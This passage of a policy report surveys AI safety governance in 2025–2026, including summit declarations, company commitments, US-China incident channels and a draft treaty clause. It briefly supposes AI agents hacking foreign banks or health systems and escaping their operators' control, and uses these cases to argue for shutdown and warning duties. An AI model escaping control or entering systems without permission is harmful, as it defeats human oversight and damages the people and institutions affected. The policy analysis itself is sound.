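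The Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the final statement of the Paris summit, does not mention thresholds. Transformer's *Leaked* noted that the subject had already been dropped from a draft. The French summit chief, Anne Bouverot, had recently called catastrophic risks "science fiction". The 61 signatories reported by tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą* included China, France, Germany and India. Britain refused to sign, partly because it wanted more on national security, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech to attack excessive regulation.

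The United States rejoined the signatories for the New Delhi text, which was mostly about spreading AI's benefits through voluntary projects. Two of the four civilian texts therefore have both Chinese and US signatures, and neither sets out specific actions for the two countries to take.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the separate summits on military AI. The Seoul blueprint called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China declined to endorse it. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, well under half the countries present signed the declaration. Delegates said this was partly because relations between the United States and Europe had soured.

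### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

The Seoul company commitments of May 2024 are the easiest of these promises to check, because they had a deadline. Each developer promised to publish a policy before the Paris summit that set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

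METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Twenty companies had signed by then, and none of the twelve was a Chinese signatory. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft by the deadline and finished it that August. The same month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

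Most of the leading American developers thus kept the promise to publish. No one can say whether they have kept the promise to stop, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any such change and keep its protections strong, but the clause still makes OpenAI's restraint depend on that of its rivals.

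Governments also have a mixed record. They missed their own deadline on thresholds. But as a result of the Bletchley summit, several created institutes to test models, and governments backed a regular scientific report on AI risks led by Yoshua Bengio.

### The Norwegian-Finnish call

Norway and Finland published their appeal on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered at the UN. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it makes three requests:

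- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating" the international institution that Støre and Stubb proposed.

The word "mandatory" is misleading here because the request is addressed to companies, and no government promised to pass a law requiring testing. The call also does not define the capability thresholds at which the institution would convene states, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and it does not address shutting a model down.

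Twenty-two leaders signed at the start: the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders from 20 countries, two of them from Finland. Some press reports incorrectly said that 22 states had signed. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was one of the 22 leaders and disclosed the Medicare breach two days later.

The United States did not join, and the day after publication President Trump told the General Assembly that the country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

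### The Paris Call

France, whose 2025 summit had passed over catastrophic risks, convened a meeting about them on 9 November 2026. About fifty people took part in person or by video, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral and the American treasury secretary. It ended with a joint declaration by governments and companies, which the French presidency published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). ABC Color gives the fullest account of the promises:

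- **Evaluation.** Signatories will build a common framework for assessing frontier models. It will give particular attention to cyberattack, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and to loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive results in standard formats in one public repository, and developers will let qualified independent experts evaluate their models.
- **Incident alerts.** They will strengthen early warning and notification of serious incidents, and will study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism. Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers.
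- **Shutdown.** Developers will set up ways to interrupt their models' operation and will strengthen internal oversight.
- **Liability.** Policymakers will clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

The French communiqué gave no timetable for any of this, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The first signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, with ten companies and four civil-society groups, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), which relays a Canadian government statement. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* adds Japan, whose prime minister attended but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The companies included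 Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google, Meta and the Chinese and American governments had not signed.

Both lists then grew. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, gave the figures for 21 November in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, and dpa-AFX quoted President Macron giving the last figure.

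| Date in 2026 | Norwegian-Finnish call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | Not yet published |
| 9 November | No count reported | 6 countries and 10 companies |
| By 21 November | 32 countries and the European Commission | 17 countries and 10 developers |
| 23 November | No count reported | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders |

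Macron counted leaders and Gill counted states, so the difference between 17 and 18 may not be a new country.

### Bridgetown and the proposed UN framework

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers planned no negotiated text and left military AI off the agenda. The hosts' closing declaration was a political appeal.

At the summit, Guterres proposed a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that need it to put these into practice. Berliner Zeitung adds that governments would report serious incidents across borders. According to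 WAM (2026), Guterres wanted common terms and comparable assessments so that one country could use another's results, but he did not want identical national laws.

The UN Secretary-General set an ambitious deadline in his speech, asking states to develop the framework "within the next year" (quoted in Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). At the closing press conference, however, he asked them only to begin discussions. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework.

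Gill had already told reporters that the framework is a structure on which countries can build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation. That makes it much easier to accept, but it also leaves the independent oversight without a legal basis, because an overseer could examine a developer's models only if national law or the developer allowed it. The United States and China had made no known commitment to the framework, though the United States sent a senior diplomat and organisers expected Chinese experts to attend.

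Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed when asked that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have an off-switch for the models it uses. She would make the off-switch a condition of purchase. A small country could already put that condition in a contract, but the supplier could refuse to sell.

A warning within 72 hours is of little use to a government with nobody to act on it. At the summit, Gill cited World Bank figures showing that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer incidents, while low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a fund for building AI capacity, with a first target of about $3 billion, but the Bridgetown declaration names no donors.

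### Whether promises prepare a treaty or replace one

Supporters of voluntary texts argue that governments need shared definitions and some experience of working together before they can write law. Nuclear safety is a good precedent. In 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on what a government should report to its neighbours after a radioactive release. After Chernobyl, the drafters of the early-notification convention worked from those guidelines, although the guidelines had not led the Soviet Union to warn other countries about the accident.

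The company policies promised in Seoul have also been useful to lawmakers, who could require something they knew companies were able to do. California's 2025 law and the EU's code of practice both expect frontier developers to have a written safety framework, much like those several companies had already adopted.

Voluntary cooperation can also build trust directly. Three days after the Paris Call, British and Norwegian ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* that they would explore exchanges between their AI bodies on testing and on the risks of advanced models. Officials who already compare test results would find it easier to agree on what a treaty should require.

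Critics think governments settle for promises because they are easy to make. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he didn't object to the declaration's contents, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". He pointed to the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months before the shooting and decided not to tell the police.

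Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, is also sceptical of a treaty. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could use their existing laws to hold developers liable.

Voluntary texts have substituted for binding rules in other forums. In the Geneva weapons talks, the United States proposed voluntary guidelines when most states wanted a binding protocol. The criticism that they do so applies less to the autumn 2026 texts, because there were no treaty negotiations on frontier models for them to displace. These texts are more likely to replace national law. A government can sign the Paris Call, announce that it is acting on AI safety, and put off a bill that its own developers would oppose.

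In Bridgetown, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets, which would address part of this criticism. If the EU or Canada put that into law, a developer that ignored the principles could lose customers. The principles would first need much more precise wording, since no regulator could fairly exclude a company for failing to "strengthen" its early warnings.

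### From promise to treaty clause

The promise on incident alerts is the closest to treaty language. According to Global News, it covers "serious cyber and AI control incidents", which is narrower than the incident-reporting rule's "serious incidents" and fits the Medicare breach rather well. Treaty drafters could keep that phrase, attach the rule's two duties to it, and start from the EU code's categories to define "serious".

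A treaty could oblige each party to require independent evaluation by law, but this would take longer because governments would have to agree on which models to cover, who is qualified to evaluate them, and how much access evaluators need. Governments promised to answer similar questions about thresholds after the Seoul summit but did not.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can easily comply with a duty to be able to shut it down. The duty would not work for a model whose files anyone can download, because the developer cannot stop other people's copies. Mistral releases such models and Hugging Face distributes them. Both signed the Paris Call, so they presumably read the shutdown promise as covering only systems they operate.

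Liability has the best legal model. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage it causes on the ground in another country, even if no one was at fault. A similar rule would cover Mottley's example of the hacked bank. Governments would probably resist paying for accidents at private companies. They might prefer a treaty that requires the developer to pay and carry insurance, as the nuclear liability conventions require of plant operators.

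OpenAI's signature on the Paris Call would not commit it to any of these treaties. Under a treaty among the governments that have signed the two calls, Australia could receive a warning from Canada or France about one of their developers, but not from the United States about one of its own.

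## Agreements between the United States and China

The United States and China did not join the Norwegian-Finnish call or the Paris Call, but in 2026 they made each other promises about AI. Most frontier developers work in one of the two countries, so a rule that bound only these two governments would cover most of the models that other countries worry about. Each can also veto a Security Council resolution. Their promises so far are political commitments and not legally binding, but the United States and the Soviet Union made binding agreements on very similar subjects during the Cold War.

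Chinese developers are close enough to American ones to matter. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best Chinese model 39 points behind the best American one in a ranking based on users' preferences. With that gap, users would prefer the American model's answer only about 55 per cent of the time. But users' preferences are weak evidence of which model is better at breaking into a network.

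### Lima, Washington and Shenzhen

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same point | Separate summaries of the meeting |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An "AI dialogue" and an incident channel | Separate announcements of outcomes |
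| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control; no mention of military decisions | Television interview with the US Treasury secretary |

In Lima, President Biden and President Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China's official summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Neither government published a signed text, so this was only a political commitment. The two countries had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that May, but according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, they never held another round.

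Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Officials held the first new round in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to "establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They used different names for the dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

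The White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents it covers or what each side must disclose, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the two sides would use it to alert each other directly to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A commentator on Huxiu wrote that the governments also disagreed over who decides whether a threat is serious. He is a weak source for private talks, but the published texts do not settle the question.

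The Shenzhen understanding is vaguer still. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone choosing its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second, if a person had launched the wider operation.

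VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In China's account, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This account is compatible with what Bessent said but does not confirm it. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on the value of at least minimal limits. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*.

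A promise can be legally binding even if it is not in a written text. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 an international court ruled that this statement bound Norway. But Denmark could show exactly what he had said and on whose behalf. Here only one side has described the promise, and it has given two versions, so a court would be very unlikely to find a legal duty.

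"Involved" may not mean much either. Huxiu relays a CNN report that, in the spring of 2026, an AI chatbot led American military analysts to believe that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Forces were already preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the claim. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is right, people were involved from the start and still nearly acted on the chatbot's mistake, and boarding the ship would not have broken the understanding that Bessent described.

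### The November dialogue

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed a further round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced whether the round took place or what it produced.

Bessent had expected officials to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that he had also suggested discussing agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin three days before the planned meeting, argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing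 a system. That discussion could eventually lead to common rules for companies, whereas an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

Competition between the two countries makes it harder for them to be candid. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" in the interview where he announced the understanding.

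### How the United States and the Soviet Union made similar promises binding

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on a direct teleprinter link between them, known as the "hotline". An annex set out the cable route, a backup radio circuit, the equipment and the division of costs. Each government had to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The memorandum took effect when it was signed, and the link opened ten weeks later.

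The hotline memorandum was binding despite its modest title, but it didn't oblige either leader to send a message. A second agreement, in September 1971, required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. It too took effect on signature, and it is the closest bilateral precedent for the incident-reporting rule.

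The navies made the next agreement. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement on incidents at sea, signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, bars ships and aircraft from simulating attacks on the other side's vessels and requires commanders to signal their intentions. The two navies also exchange information about collisions and meet every year to review the agreement. The agreement was much easier to accept because it limits dangerous behaviour without limiting the number of ships.

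A day later, Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements on missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptors each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Satellites would be much less useful for checking an AI agreement.

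In all these agreements, both sides signed a text setting out what each must do. The two governments started with agreements on communication and accidents, and accepted limits on major weapons only after several years. The United States and China could follow that order. They already have a 1998 military agreement under which officers discuss safety at sea and in the air, and they met under it in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit.

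The 1998 agreement also shows how easily contact can break down. Its meetings stopped in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A binding duty to respond would make such a refusal a breach of law, though it would not guarantee a response.

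### Treaties and executive agreements in American law

The word "treaty" has a narrower meaning in US law than in international law. In US law, it means an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present have approved it. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in this way, by 88 votes to 2.

Other binding agreements are executive agreements. Congress can authorise one by an ordinary majority in each house, as it did for the Interim Agreement. The president can also make one on his own authority, as Kennedy did for the hotline agreement and Nixon did for the Incidents at Sea Agreement. International law treats all of these as treaties, so the other country's rights do not depend on how the president chose to make the agreement.

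A US president can make only some agreements with China alone. He could probably agree that officials will exchange warnings, because conducting foreign relations is part of his job. He could not use such an agreement to impose a general reporting duty on OpenAI without authority from Congress. A 1961 law also bars him from agreeing to significant limits on American forces or weapons, including autonomous weapons, unless the Senate approves a treaty or Congress passes a law.

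Both kinds of agreement can end according to their own terms. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed a party to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 without a vote in Congress, and the treaty ended the following June. President Carter had ended a defence treaty with Taiwan in a similar way, and the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit by members of Congress who objected. In practice, Senate approval makes an agreement harder to enter but not much harder to leave. Even so, an agreement with a notice period protects the other side more than a statement that a president can abandon without notice.

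### What a binding incident channel would say

The following text would turn the Washington promise into a legal duty:

> Each Party shall warn the other within 72 hours of learning that an AI system developed or operated in its territory has entered computer systems in the other's territory without permission, or has escaped its operator's control in a way that could cause serious harm there. Each warning shall give the time of the incident, the systems affected and any known way to limit the harm. Each Party shall keep a contact point open at all hours. This agreement enters into force on signature, and either Party may end it on six months' written notice.

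The present channel has no published duty to warn, no deadline and no list of incidents. The draft's 72-hour deadline begins when the government learns of the incident, so the president could accept the draft without a new law. Each country would still have to require developers to report incidents promptly to their own government.

Both governments would want an exception for their own intelligence operations, since neither will disclose its hacking to the target. The draft also leaves out the theft of models. If American officials suspected that Chinese spies had stolen a model, they would probably not want to tell Beijing within three days.

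A system of this kind has some support in China. Li Yan, who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research body, has proposed that the two countries exchange early warnings and incident reports and set clear limits on high-risk behaviour. Her proposal does not commit the Chinese government.

### Rules made without the other countries

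Two governments can agree much faster than 128 or 193, and the United States and China control access to most of the developers whose conduct matters. If they wanted a wider rule, they could also take a shared text to the Security Council, where they hold two of the five vetoes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with a deal between rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union.

Other countries have reason to be wary of such agreements. On the day of the Shenzhen talks, Trump and Xi also met President Putin, and the three issued a declaration that criticised international courts. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think-tank, responded that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". He was talking about the declaration, not AI, but the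 same worry applies. China also says the UN should play the central role in governing AI, which is hard to reconcile with writing the first rules in private with Washington.

A treaty between the United States and China would not bind other countries, and it might not benefit them either. Under the draft above, the United States would have to warn China about an OpenAI agent in a Chinese health portal, but would not have to warn Australia about the same agent in Medicare. The two powers might also define "serious incident" to suit themselves, and other governments would then find it hard to renegotiate the definition.

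The United States and China could avoid much of this by promising the same warning to every affected state. Under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty can give rights to countries outside it, which are presumed to accept them. They could also open the agreement to other states. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did this with their 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Around a hundred states signed it within months, but China refused to join and denounced it as a fraud by the nuclear powers.

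The objection is therefore much weaker against a duty to warn than against limits on who may build advanced models. A duty to warn would burden mainly the two countries that wrote it. Limits on development could preserve their lead, especially if the two countries used the Security Council to impose those limits on states that had never agreed to them.
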